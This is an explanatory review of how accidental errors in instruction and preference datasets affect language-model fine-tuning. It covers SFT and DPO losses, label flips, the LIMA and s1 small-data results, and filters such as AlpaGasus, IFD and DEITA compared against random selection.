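# How errors in instruction and preference data affect language models

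## How instruction and preference data train a model, and how errors enter them

Developers first train a large language model on a huge body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue a document but often fails to do what a user asks, so developers train it further to make it an assistant, a stage called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller and more deliberately chosen set of data, made up of example answers to instructions and judgments about which of two answers is better. Both kinds of data contain mistakes. For example, someone may write down a wrong average, or click on the worse of two answers at the end of a long shift. These mistakes are accidental, unlike data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples on purpose.

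A small amount of fine-tuning data can have a large effect on a model, which is one reason the data's quality attracts attention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early assistant. The training data covered about 13,000 prompts with example answers and about 33,000 prompts for which contractors had ranked model outputs. The contractors preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

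### Learning from example answers

The first stage uses instruction data: pairs of an instruction x and an example response y. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model so that it assigns a higher probability to the example response, token by token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method as standard practice and as ordinary supervised learning at its core. Training drives down a quantity called the loss, which for one pair is

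L_SFT = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the language model, yₜ is the t-th token of the response, and π(yₜ | …) is the probability that the model gives this token after the instruction and the earlier tokens of the response. Σₜ is the sum over all the tokens, and log is the natural logarithm. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with probability 0.02 adds about 3.9.

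The formula does not depend on whether the response is true. *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2024), a study of errors in instruction data, gives an example from Alpaca, a popular training set written by another language model. The instruction asks for the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11. The response correctly gives the sum as 34 and divides it by 5, but gives the result as 6.4 instead of 6.8. SFT raises the probability of every token in this response, so the example trains the model on both a correct method and a wrong digit. If the model already favoured 6.8, the wrong digit may well be the least probable token in the response, in which case it adds more to the loss than any other token.

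### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. The second stage therefore uses preference comparisons, each consisting of a prompt x with two responses, one marked chosen (y_c) and the other rejected (y_r). To get from comparisons to scores, researchers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is

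P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The Bradley-Terry model therefore already includes a chance that the better response loses, which is 27% when its lead is 1.

A reward model is a model that learns these scores from data. Developers usually make one by taking a fine-tuned language model and replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Its loss on one comparison is

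L_RM = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where r is now the reward model's own score. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin, and training widens it. The usual test is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Since people labelled the held-out comparisons too, the test contains the same sorts of mistake as the training data. Ouyang and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 72% for their reward models on the labellers who had supplied the training data, and those labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

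In the original recipe, reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. With this method, a labelling error affects the language model only indirectly, through the reward model's scores.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the same goal: high reward, minus β times a measure of how far the model π has moved from a fixed reference model π_ref, which is normally the SFT model. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. For any reward function, the model that best meets this goal has an exact formula:

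π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is too expensive to compute in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a margin h that depends on nothing but the two language models:

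h = β [log π(y_c | x)/π_ref(y_c | x) − log π(y_r | x)/π_ref(y_r | x)]

L_DPO = −log σ(h)

The first logarithm measures how much more probable the chosen response has become since the start of training, and the second measures the same change for the rejected response. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), dropping the separate reward model makes training much simpler to implement and more stable.

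For example, a prompt asks for the average of 10, 12 and 15. The chosen response is the correct answer, "12.33", and the rejected one is "12.67", a wrong answer that appears in Alpaca. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.20 and the wrong one 0.30, and that after some training the model gives them 0.40 and 0.15. The ratio is 2 for the correct answer and ½ for the wrong one, so the bracket is 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386. If β is 0.1, the value Yeh and Li (2025) use in *Clean First, Align Later* for their experiments on cleaning preference data, then h is 0.139.

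| Situation | h | σ(h) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, π equal to π_ref | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| After some training, correct label | 0.139 | 0.535 | 0.626 |
| Same model, label flipped | −0.139 | 0.465 | 0.765 |

With the correct label, the loss has fallen from its starting value. If an annotator had marked "12.67" as the chosen response, the same improvement in the model would have raised the loss. Training on that comparison would then push the probabilities back towards the wrong answer, more strongly as h becomes more negative.

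### Four public datasets

Much of the evidence about errors comes from four public datasets, which differ in who or what produced the labels.

- Alpaca, from Stanford, contains 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from 175 pairs that people had written and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate the rest for under $500, which makes that model the teacher model, a stronger model whose outputs serve as training data for another.
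- HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains 169,352 comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers converse with language models and pick one of two responses at each turn.
- UltraFeedback has a judge model in place of human annotators: GPT-4 scored responses from 17 models for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The version that Yeh and Li use turns the scores into 60,917 comparisons.
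- HelpSteer2 is much smaller, with 9,125 pairs of responses. Three to five paid annotators rated each response on five qualities, among them correctness and verbosity, and crowdworkers later compared the two responses in each pair directly, on a scale with seven options.

### Errors in instruction data

The mean of 6.4 is simply wrong. In other examples, the response does not fit its instruction. One Alpaca instruction asks for the greatest common factor of 2, 4 and 2008, and the response gives the greatest common factor of 2, 4 and 8, although both are 2. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also describe a request for the average of some numbers where the response is code that could calculate it.

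Sometimes the instruction is garbled or incomplete. An Alpaca example asks for a tweet summarizing "this article about an animal rescue in Thailand", but the field that should hold the article contains only the words "The article". The response is fluent and on topic, but it includes the made-up detail that the rescue freed 63 bears. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count such cases as errors because a model should ask for the missing text, whereas SFT on this example makes it more likely to invent content.

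To see which faults were common, the researchers compared Alpaca with a version that volunteers had partly corrected, and identified 146 flawed examples. More than half (77) contained noise, such as a stray "No input required" in the input field. Another 29 required something a text-only model cannot handle, such as a photograph, and 13 gave too little information to complete the task. Only 27 had an incorrect output or a factual or arithmetic mistake. These proportions are a poor guide to Alpaca as a whole, since the sample came from examples that the volunteers had already changed or removed. The examples were also hard to judge, and the annotators, though all experts, sometimes missed crucial details and revised their verdicts in discussion.

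A single error in instruction data can also repeat throughout a task. Many instruction sets are made from older datasets by using one template to turn thousands of records into instructions, so a fault in the template or the source data can affect the whole task. Weber-Genzel and colleagues looked for such errors in Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of about 1,600 such tasks, by checking what reviewers had changed before the final version. In 17 tasks, at least 90% of the changed examples had contained an error. A model trained on the earlier version would have been trained on the same mistake many times.

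### Errors in comparisons

The basic error in preference data is the label flip, where the worse response is marked as chosen. Recording "12.67" as better than "12.33" would be a flip if 12.33 were the correct answer. Flips can come from inattention, from annotators who cannot check the answer, or from mishandling the labels afterwards. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers who were trying to provoke bad behaviour to select the more harmful response, so those choices must be reversed before they are used to train a harmless model. This direction is easy to confuse, and Yeh and Li describe the same workers as choosing the less harmful response.

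One mistake in a ranking can produce several wrong comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeller rank between four and nine responses, then split every ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons, and a labeller who mistakenly puts the best response last reverses eight of them.

Two comparisons can also contradict each other, when one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. OpenAI's labellers agree about 73% of the time, so two of them judging the same pair will contradict each other roughly one time in four. In the reward model's loss, the two comparisons together contribute −log σ(m) − log σ(−m), where m is the score of A minus the score of B. This sum is smallest at m = 0, so training pulls the two scores towards a tie. Neither annotator has necessarily made an error, since they may want different things from an answer.

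How much damage flips do depends heavily on where they fall. Random flips strike every comparison with the same probability, the flip rate ε. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, create them deliberately for their experiments, by swapping the chosen and rejected responses with a fixed probability. If people would prefer A to B with probability p, then after random flips the data show A winning with probability

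(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

For p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this comes to 0.74. A's lead is smaller, but A stays ahead for any flip rate below one half, so a reward model can still recover the right order with enough data.

Example-dependent flips, whose probability varies from one comparison to the next, carry no such guarantee. Suppose one comparison in ten pairs a short, good answer with a long, poor one. Careful readers would prefer the short answer 70% of the time, but hurried annotators flip 60% of these labels because they are impressed by length. The same formula gives the short answer a win rate of 0.46, so the data favour the worse response, even though the flip rate over the whole dataset is only 6%. Adding more data of the same kind would only strengthen the evidence for the worse response.

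Real flips are probably closer to the second kind. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators agreed less often when the two responses were closer in quality. They also found many more near-identical pairs in HH-RLHF, where both responses come from the same family of models, than in UltraFeedback. Flips between close responses may matter less than flips caused by a shared bias, because preferring the slightly worse of two similar answers does little harm.

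### What researchers dispute

Some researchers hold that wrong answers in instruction data damage a model, others that the model mostly ignores them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues saw signs of both in preliminary experiments. Correcting the errors in about 8% of the training examples raised a model's score only from 35.7 to 35.9 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers. But T0, a public model that had seen only empty answers for one question template, always gave an empty answer to it. Researchers also disagree about whether flipped labels in comparison data average out, as random flips should given enough data, or follow patterns that a model will learn. They disagree about the remedy too. Some train with a noise-robust objective, a loss function designed to give good results even when some labels are wrong. Others find the comparisons that look mistaken and either remove them or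 reverse their labels.

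## The case that a small, carefully chosen instruction set is enough

A developer worried about mistakes in a large instruction set like Alpaca can use a small one instead. Checking Alpaca's 52,000 examples by hand is a huge job, but a small team can write or check a thousand. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that a thousand good examples are enough to turn a strong pretrained model into a competitive assistant.

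*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* bases its case for a small instruction set on what it calls the superficial alignment hypothesis: "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". On this view, fine-tuning only teaches the model which format to use with people. The model can already write like a textbook, a forum quarrel or an advertisement, so a few examples may be enough to steer it towards the style of a helpful assistant.

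If the hypothesis is right and fine-tuning teaches only format, then the Alpaca example that gives a mean as 6.4 instead of 6.8 mainly trains the model to show the sum and the division before the result, and has little effect on its arithmetic. A stray "No input required" might do more harm, because it is an error of format. So someone who fully accepts the hypothesis has reason to choose examples carefully, but little reason to worry about wrong facts in them.

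### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues started from LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model from Meta with 65 billion parameters. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 200 from the how-to site wikiHow. Another 150 were stories and poems from a Reddit forum, and 50 came from Super-NaturalInstructions. The researchers wrote the last 200 answers themselves. The whole set is about 750,000 tokens.

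"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a training set designed to have varied prompts and uniform responses. Its Stack Exchange portion includes only top answers with a score of at least 10, and excludes any that are shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, are written in the first person, or refer to other answers. Requiring a high score probably favours correct answers, but the other filters check length and tone, not correctness.

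To test the resulting model, also called LIMA, the researchers showed crowdworkers 300 prompts, each with one response from LIMA and one from a rival. The crowdworkers preferred LIMA's response or called a tie in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, the model that had written Alpaca's answers. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of its comparisons. The results were similar when GPT-4 was the judge. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and found that half were excellent and six failed to do what the prompt asked.

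A smaller experiment on conversation is perhaps the best evidence for the hypothesis. The thousand examples contained no dialogues, and LIMA lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in six of ten tests. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues and trained again from the start. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. Thirty dialogues could hardly teach a model to converse, so it must have had most of that ability already.

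Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned LIMA's base model, LLaMA 65B, on the Alpaca dataset. This comparison bears most directly on errors. The Alpaca model tended to give worse responses than LIMA, despite having 52 times as much training data. Alpaca certainly contains mistakes, but the datasets differ in other ways too. A language model wrote Alpaca's answers, while people wrote nearly all of LIMA's, and the LIMA team worked to give theirs a consistent voice. Any of these differences could explain the result.

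### What the ablations changed

Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the causes with ablations, experiments that change one factor at a time. They used a smaller LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and had ChatGPT grade the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

To test the effect of quantity, the researchers trained on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange data. The grade stayed about level, although the largest sample was 16 times the size of the smallest. To test diversity, they compared 2,000 Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Stack Exchange did significantly better, though the researchers concede that the two sites differ in other ways. To test quality, they compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 unfiltered ones, and the filtered set scored about 0.5 points higher.

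That half point is the closest LIMA comes to measuring the effect of bad answers, but it does not isolate errors, because the filters removed unpopular, short and chatty answers all at once. The grading instructions given to ChatGPT also do not mention accuracy, and they reserve the top grade for answers that make good use of headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model that had learned false claims from its training data could have scored a 6 by presenting them well. To measure the effect of errors, an experiment would have to change only whether the answers are right, keep the prompts, style and number of examples the same, and then test for accuracy.

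### How the verdict depends on the test

Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, evaluated LIMA's examples with two kinds of test. They fine-tuned two open models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or the much larger Instruct sets that the models' developer had used, which had 59,300 examples for MPT-7B and 56,200 for MPT-30B. The Instruct sets consist mostly of short questions and answers, and the MPT-30B set includes a good deal of reading comprehension.

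GPT-4 chose the LIMA-trained model over the Instruct-trained one 60.7% of the time at 30 billion parameters and 54.7% of the time at 7 billion. On 34 benchmarks, including MMLU (a large set of multiple-choice exam questions), the LIMA-trained models beat the untuned ones but fell behind the Instruct-trained ones, particularly in reading comprehension.

LIMA-trained models wrote longer answers with more bullet points, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may rate answers higher just for having these features. They also trained each model only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

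Models trained on a mixture of LIMA and Instruct data did well on both tests. MPT-30B trained on LIMA plus 1,000 Instruct examples came close to the full Instruct model on the benchmarks. GPT-4 preferred it to the LIMA-only model 46.7% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the full Instruct model. For MPT-7B, the mixture used 5,000 Instruct examples, and GPT-4 preferred the result to the LIMA-only model 65.1% of the time.

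Jha and colleagues had picked these Instruct examples at random. Even on their own, the 1,000 examples (5,000 for the smaller model) matched the full set on the benchmarks. This supports half of the case for small sets. It suggests that tens of thousands of examples are often unnecessary, but a random sample has about the same share of errors as the set it comes from, so careful choice cannot explain the result. (Whether automatic filters can beat random choice is a separate dispute.)

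Stronger evidence against judging by preference came a year later. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They then gave both models the GSM8K test.

| Model | Correct answers | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B with LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% |
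| Llama-3 8B with 1,000 GSM8K examples | 46.5% | 0.24% |

Given LIMA's own prompt, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong, so LIMA's headline comparisons could have missed serious harm to a model's accuracy. The problem does not affect every task, since the judge and the accuracy scores agreed on questions that require combining two facts.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the hypothesis more directly, by fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding and other tasks. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

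P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant for each model and task. Under this power law every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, though this obviously has to stop before 100%. The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by type. Mistakes of format had mostly gone after 100 examples, while mistakes of reasoning continued to fall up to the full training set, which for GSM8K was 7,500 examples. Format is indeed quick to learn, as Zhou and colleagues believed, but the models were learning something else as well.

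The steady gains seem to conflict with Jha and colleagues' finding that 1,000 random examples worked as well as 56,200. This is probably because most of their benchmarks require a short answer or a choice between options, and a model has less to learn from worked examples for such tasks.

Fine-tuning can also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training data ended. The model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly before fine-tuning on the events and 65% after. Some of this was memorization, since the training used the same questions. But accuracy also rose from 12% to 37% on questions that required the model to combine the new fact with something else. If a model can learn true facts this way, it can presumably learn false ones too, so wrong answers in the fine-tuning data can do harm even though most knowledge comes from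 pretraining. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes other work in which forcing new knowledge into a model at this stage made it invent more facts, which suggests that this kind of learning has limits.

### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025 two groups extended the claim from style to difficult mathematics, where most researchers had assumed that fine-tuning needed far more data. Both groups started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that had already been through ordinary instruction training. They fine-tuned it on long reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem, checks its steps and often starts again before it answers.

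For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write a reasoning trace and a solution for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that Qwen models could already solve, then sampled 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. Training on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning made it continue for longer and raised the score to 56.7%.

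AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, one problem more than training on the chosen thousand, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 13.3 points worse to 20.0 points better. A random thousand scored 36.7%, and a thousand chosen only for variety scored 26.7%. Choosing examples carefully therefore seems to have helped on this exam, but on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all these versions scored between 90% and 93%.

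Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used even fewer examples. They went through tens of millions of problems to find 817 that strong models often failed, kept only solutions with correct final answers, and then picked those with clear structure and frequent checking. They compared the result with two large public sets on the same base model:

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
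|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |

OpenThoughts is the fairer comparison, because its solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that also supplied some of LIMO's. The gap is about two problems on AIME but much larger on MATH500. The base model scores 16.5% on AIME here and 26.7% on the same exam in *s1*, so comparisons across the two papers need some caution.

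Ye and colleagues think that once a model has enough knowledge from pretraining, a few good examples can show it how to use that knowledge. In support, they trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5, on the same 817 examples, and it reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024. They also collected solutions of five quality levels for the same 500 problems. Training on the best level gave a score about 15 points higher on AIME than training on the worst. Unlike LIMA's comparison, this one holds the questions fixed. But the levels describe how well a solution is organized, explained and checked, so the result shows that a large gap can arise from something other than wrong answers.

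The s1 data fit even less well with the idea that small sets work because they are free of errors. Muennighoff and colleagues required a correct answer for only some of their sources, since they cared more about the process of reasoning. A language model later graded 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions as correct. When the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write new traces for the same questions, the share graded correct rose to 63.0%, and the trained model's score on the 2025 exam rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The new set therefore did at least as well as LIMO, which scored 44.6% with final answers that had been checked and were correct, even though more than a third of the new solutions were graded wrong. The two sets also differ in their teacher models and questions, so this comparison doesn't prove that wrong solutions are harmless. Other researchers have tested that claim directly.

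### Where the claim stands in 2026

s1's scores are no longer impressive. OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 83.8% on AIME 2024 when Muennighoff and colleagues updated their paper. It is less clear whether a thousand examples can replace a very large set. A model DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, well ahead of s1, but it only matched the retrained s1 on the 2025 exam, at 49.6%.

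The broader idea is still popular. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result as evidence that the ability to reason is latent in a pretrained model. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough, and the structure and quality of the data matter more than the amount.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle what the hypothesis means. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of δ:

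C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or changes to the weights, so the measure can compare different ways of adapting a model. In these terms, the hypothesis is that short programs are enough to adapt a pretrained model to many hard tasks. The researchers found that a program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a paragraph of plain text, brought the pretrained model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Before this, none of the pretrained models they tested had scored above 29.6%.

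This definition also answers part of Raghavendra and colleagues' criticism, because a short program can bring a model to a good score even if the best possible score needs far more data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got Olmo3-32B to 78.4% with 151 kilobytes and could not do much better with their largest programs, which suggests that gaining the last few points would take a much longer program. The weaker form of the hypothesis, that a little data can produce most of the improvement, has therefore held up better than the claim that fine-tuning teaches only style. Neither covers the effect of errors in the data, because the measure is based on the shortest program that works, which a developer with a flawed dataset does not have.

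Small sets may owe some of their success to repetition, which complicates comparisons with large ones. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B either for 128 passes over 400 reasoning traces or for one pass over 51,200, which is the same amount of training. The model trained on the small set scored 12 to 26 points higher on AIME and on a set of graduate-level science questions. Zhou and colleagues also repeated their data, training LIMA for up to 15 passes.

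Repeated training on a small set could make its errors matter more. The gains in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments levelled off only when the model had fully memorized its training data, and a model that memorizes 400 solutions also learns any wrong ones among them. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that low-quality solutions can reduce performance broadly, while long traces with verified answers improve it across subjects. However, it also found that traces from a simple arithmetic game improved strong models on mathematics, code and science, which suggests that models pick up habits such as checking and backtracking more than particular answers. Wrong solutions can also contain those habits, and s1 improved after five passes over a set in which nearly half the solutions were wrong.

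## Whether scoring instruction data with a model beats choosing at random

The LIMA team assembled its small training set by hand, but a developer can instead have a model score every example in a large dataset and train on those with the highest scores. Several such filters have produced models that do better than one trained on the whole dataset. But Jha and colleagues had good results with a random sample, which requires no scoring, so a filter is only worth using if it beats a random sample of the same size.

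### Grading the answers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, filtered the Alpaca dataset by giving ChatGPT each instruction with its response and asking it to rate the response's accuracy from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5 and fine-tuned LLaMA models on them.

GPT-4 rated the resulting models above both models trained on all of Alpaca and models trained on a random 9,000 examples. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter model with the one trained on all of Alpaca on 160 prompts, and it won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. Benchmarks showed smaller differences. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 36.9% for the model trained on the random sample and 40.9% for the one trained on the full dataset. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it solved one more problem than the model trained on the random sample.

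Most of the examples that the filter removed were probably not wrong. Chen and colleagues also tried a threshold of 4, which kept about 39,000 examples. ChatGPT graded in steps of half a point, so roughly 30,000 of the removed examples must have scored exactly 4, and only 13,000 scored lower. Some low-scoring examples had real faults, such as blank responses. But a comparison of commercial and investment banks got a 4 for lacking specific examples, although ChatGPT called it mostly accurate. ChatGPT was equally strict with Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 examples written by employees of the company Databricks. When an instruction asked for at least seven crops grown in California, a correct list of seven lost a point because California grows other crops too.

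The model trained on the 39,000 Alpaca examples left after removing the worst 13,000 beat the full-data model on two test sets and had no advantage on the other two. This is less than expected if wrong answers were Alpaca's main problem, because removing the worst examples should then have produced most of the gain from filtering. Chen and colleagues conclude that low-quality data harms a model, but at their threshold "low quality" mostly means a lack of detail.

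### Measuring how much the instruction helps

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) does not require a judge. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, compared how well a model predicts a response with and without its instruction. Let L(y | x) be the SFT loss on a response y to an instruction x, divided by the number of tokens in y, and let L(y) be the same quantity without the instruction. The score is their ratio:

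IFD = L(y | x) / L(y)

Other versions use perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing between six equally likely ones. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) define IFD as the perplexity with the instruction divided by the perplexity without it.

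Suppose a response has a perplexity of 6 with its instruction and 10 without. Its IFD is 0.6, so the instruction makes the response much easier to predict. If the perplexity is 11 with the instruction and 10 without, the IFD is 1.1. The instruction makes this response harder to predict, which suggests that the two do not belong together. Using loss instead of perplexity gives 0.78 and 1.04 for these examples. Both versions score the second example above 1, but they can rank other examples differently. A response with a perplexity of 1.5 with its instruction and 2 without scores 0.75 by perplexity, which is higher than the first example, but 0.58 by loss, which is lower.

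The method discards examples that score above 1 and keeps those with the highest scores below 1. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that the model can already follow the instruction and has little to learn from the example. One instruction asked for a famous quotation from *Pride and Prejudice*, and the response correctly gave the novel's well-known first sentence but scored only 0.053.

IFD may therefore detect a response attached to the wrong instruction, but it will usually not detect a wrong answer that is on topic. In the Alpaca example that gives a mean as 6.4 instead of 6.8, the response includes the sum and the division, so the wrong digit is about as improbable without the instruction as with it. The error adds roughly the same amount to both losses, which moves their ratio towards 1 and makes the example slightly more likely to be selected. In the perplexity version, this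 effect almost disappears because a ratio of perplexities depends only on the difference between the losses.

On the Alpaca dataset, examples selected by a model's scores worked better than a random sample of the same size. Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B briefly on 1,000 varied examples, used it to score the whole dataset, and then trained a fresh model on the top 5%. In a test with 100 prompts, people preferred this model to one trained on a random 5% by 58 to 19, with 23 ties, and to the official Alpaca model by 49 to 26. It scored 36.5% on MMLU, compared with 32.9% for the model trained on the random sample and 41.7% for the one trained on the full dataset. It also tended to do worse than the full-data model in mathematics and coding.

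Superfiltering makes the scoring much faster by using GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, without further training. GPT-2 took 8 minutes to filter Alpaca, compared with 161 minutes for LLaMA2-7B. Only 28% of the examples in GPT-2's top 5% were also in LLaMA2-7B's, but in GPT-4's comparisons, models trained on either set beat a model trained on all of Alpaca, so quite different subsets seem to work.

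### Combining difficulty, quality and variety

*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduces DEITA, a filter that scores the complexity of an instruction and the quality of its response separately. The researchers had ChatGPT make each of 2,000 Alpaca instructions harder five times in succession. ChatGPT then scored the six versions side by side, because it gave most examples similar scores when it scored them one at a time. The researchers trained a LLaMA model on these scores to predict the complexity of any instruction. They trained another to predict the quality of a response, using responses that ChatGPT had improved step by step. DEITA multiplies the two scores, ranks the examples by the result, and selects from the top, skipping any example that is too similar to one it has already selected.

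With 6,000 examples from a pool of 300,000, DEITA scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10. A random 6,000 scored 5.84. Liu and colleagues also tested individual scores, both on this pool and on a noisier one of 100,000 examples from Alpaca, Dolly and two other datasets:

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Cleaner pool | Noisier pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
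| ChatGPT's accuracy grade | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Highest IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| DEITA's quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| DEITA's complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |

The accuracy grade is the method from *AlpaGasus*. It was applied here to only 50,000 examples from each pool to save money, and it did worse than random selection on both. IFD did very badly on the noisier pool, but this may be partly an artefact of how the examples were selected. Liu and colleagues describe taking the highest scores without a cut-off at 1, so the top of the ranking would consist of the mismatched pairs that the cut-off is meant to remove.

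### Two challenges from 2024

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, objected that researchers had tested filters on small datasets, while real instruction training often uses hundreds of thousands of examples or more. They chose 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million, and from the 440,000 English conversations in WildChat, a record of real people talking to ChatGPT. They tried six methods, among them IFD, that need no outside judge, and drew five random samples for comparison. The scores below are averages over tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and following instructions:

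| Pool and base model | Full data | Five random samples | IFD | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Llama3-8B | 57.2 | 51.6–54.0 | 48.7 | 53.5 |
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 59.7 | 57.0–59.3 | 55.1 | 59.6 |
| WildChat, Llama3-8B | 54.6 | 52.8–54.4 | 53.1 | 54.6 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 61.7 | 58.5–59.6 | 57.4 | 60.5 |

IFD did worse than every random sample in three of the four settings. The best of the six methods slightly beat the highest-scoring random sample in three of the four, but which method was best varied, and the best of six scores tends to be higher than the score of any one method chosen in advance. None of the methods was significantly better than random (p-values of 0.30 or more), but the test pooled scores from tasks of very different difficulty and could easily have missed a gain of a point or two. Xia and colleagues left out filters that use an outside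 judge, including AlpaGasus and DEITA, because of the cost of scoring a million examples.

Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested AlpaGasus, DEITA, IFD and a rule that takes the longest responses. They selected between 1,000 and 10,000 examples from four pools of 15,000 to 196,000, and drew three random samples for each setting. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares responses, and its lead shrank between 5,000 and 10,000 examples. On Dolly, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a developer who ran a trial at the smaller size would have picked the wrong filter for the larger one.

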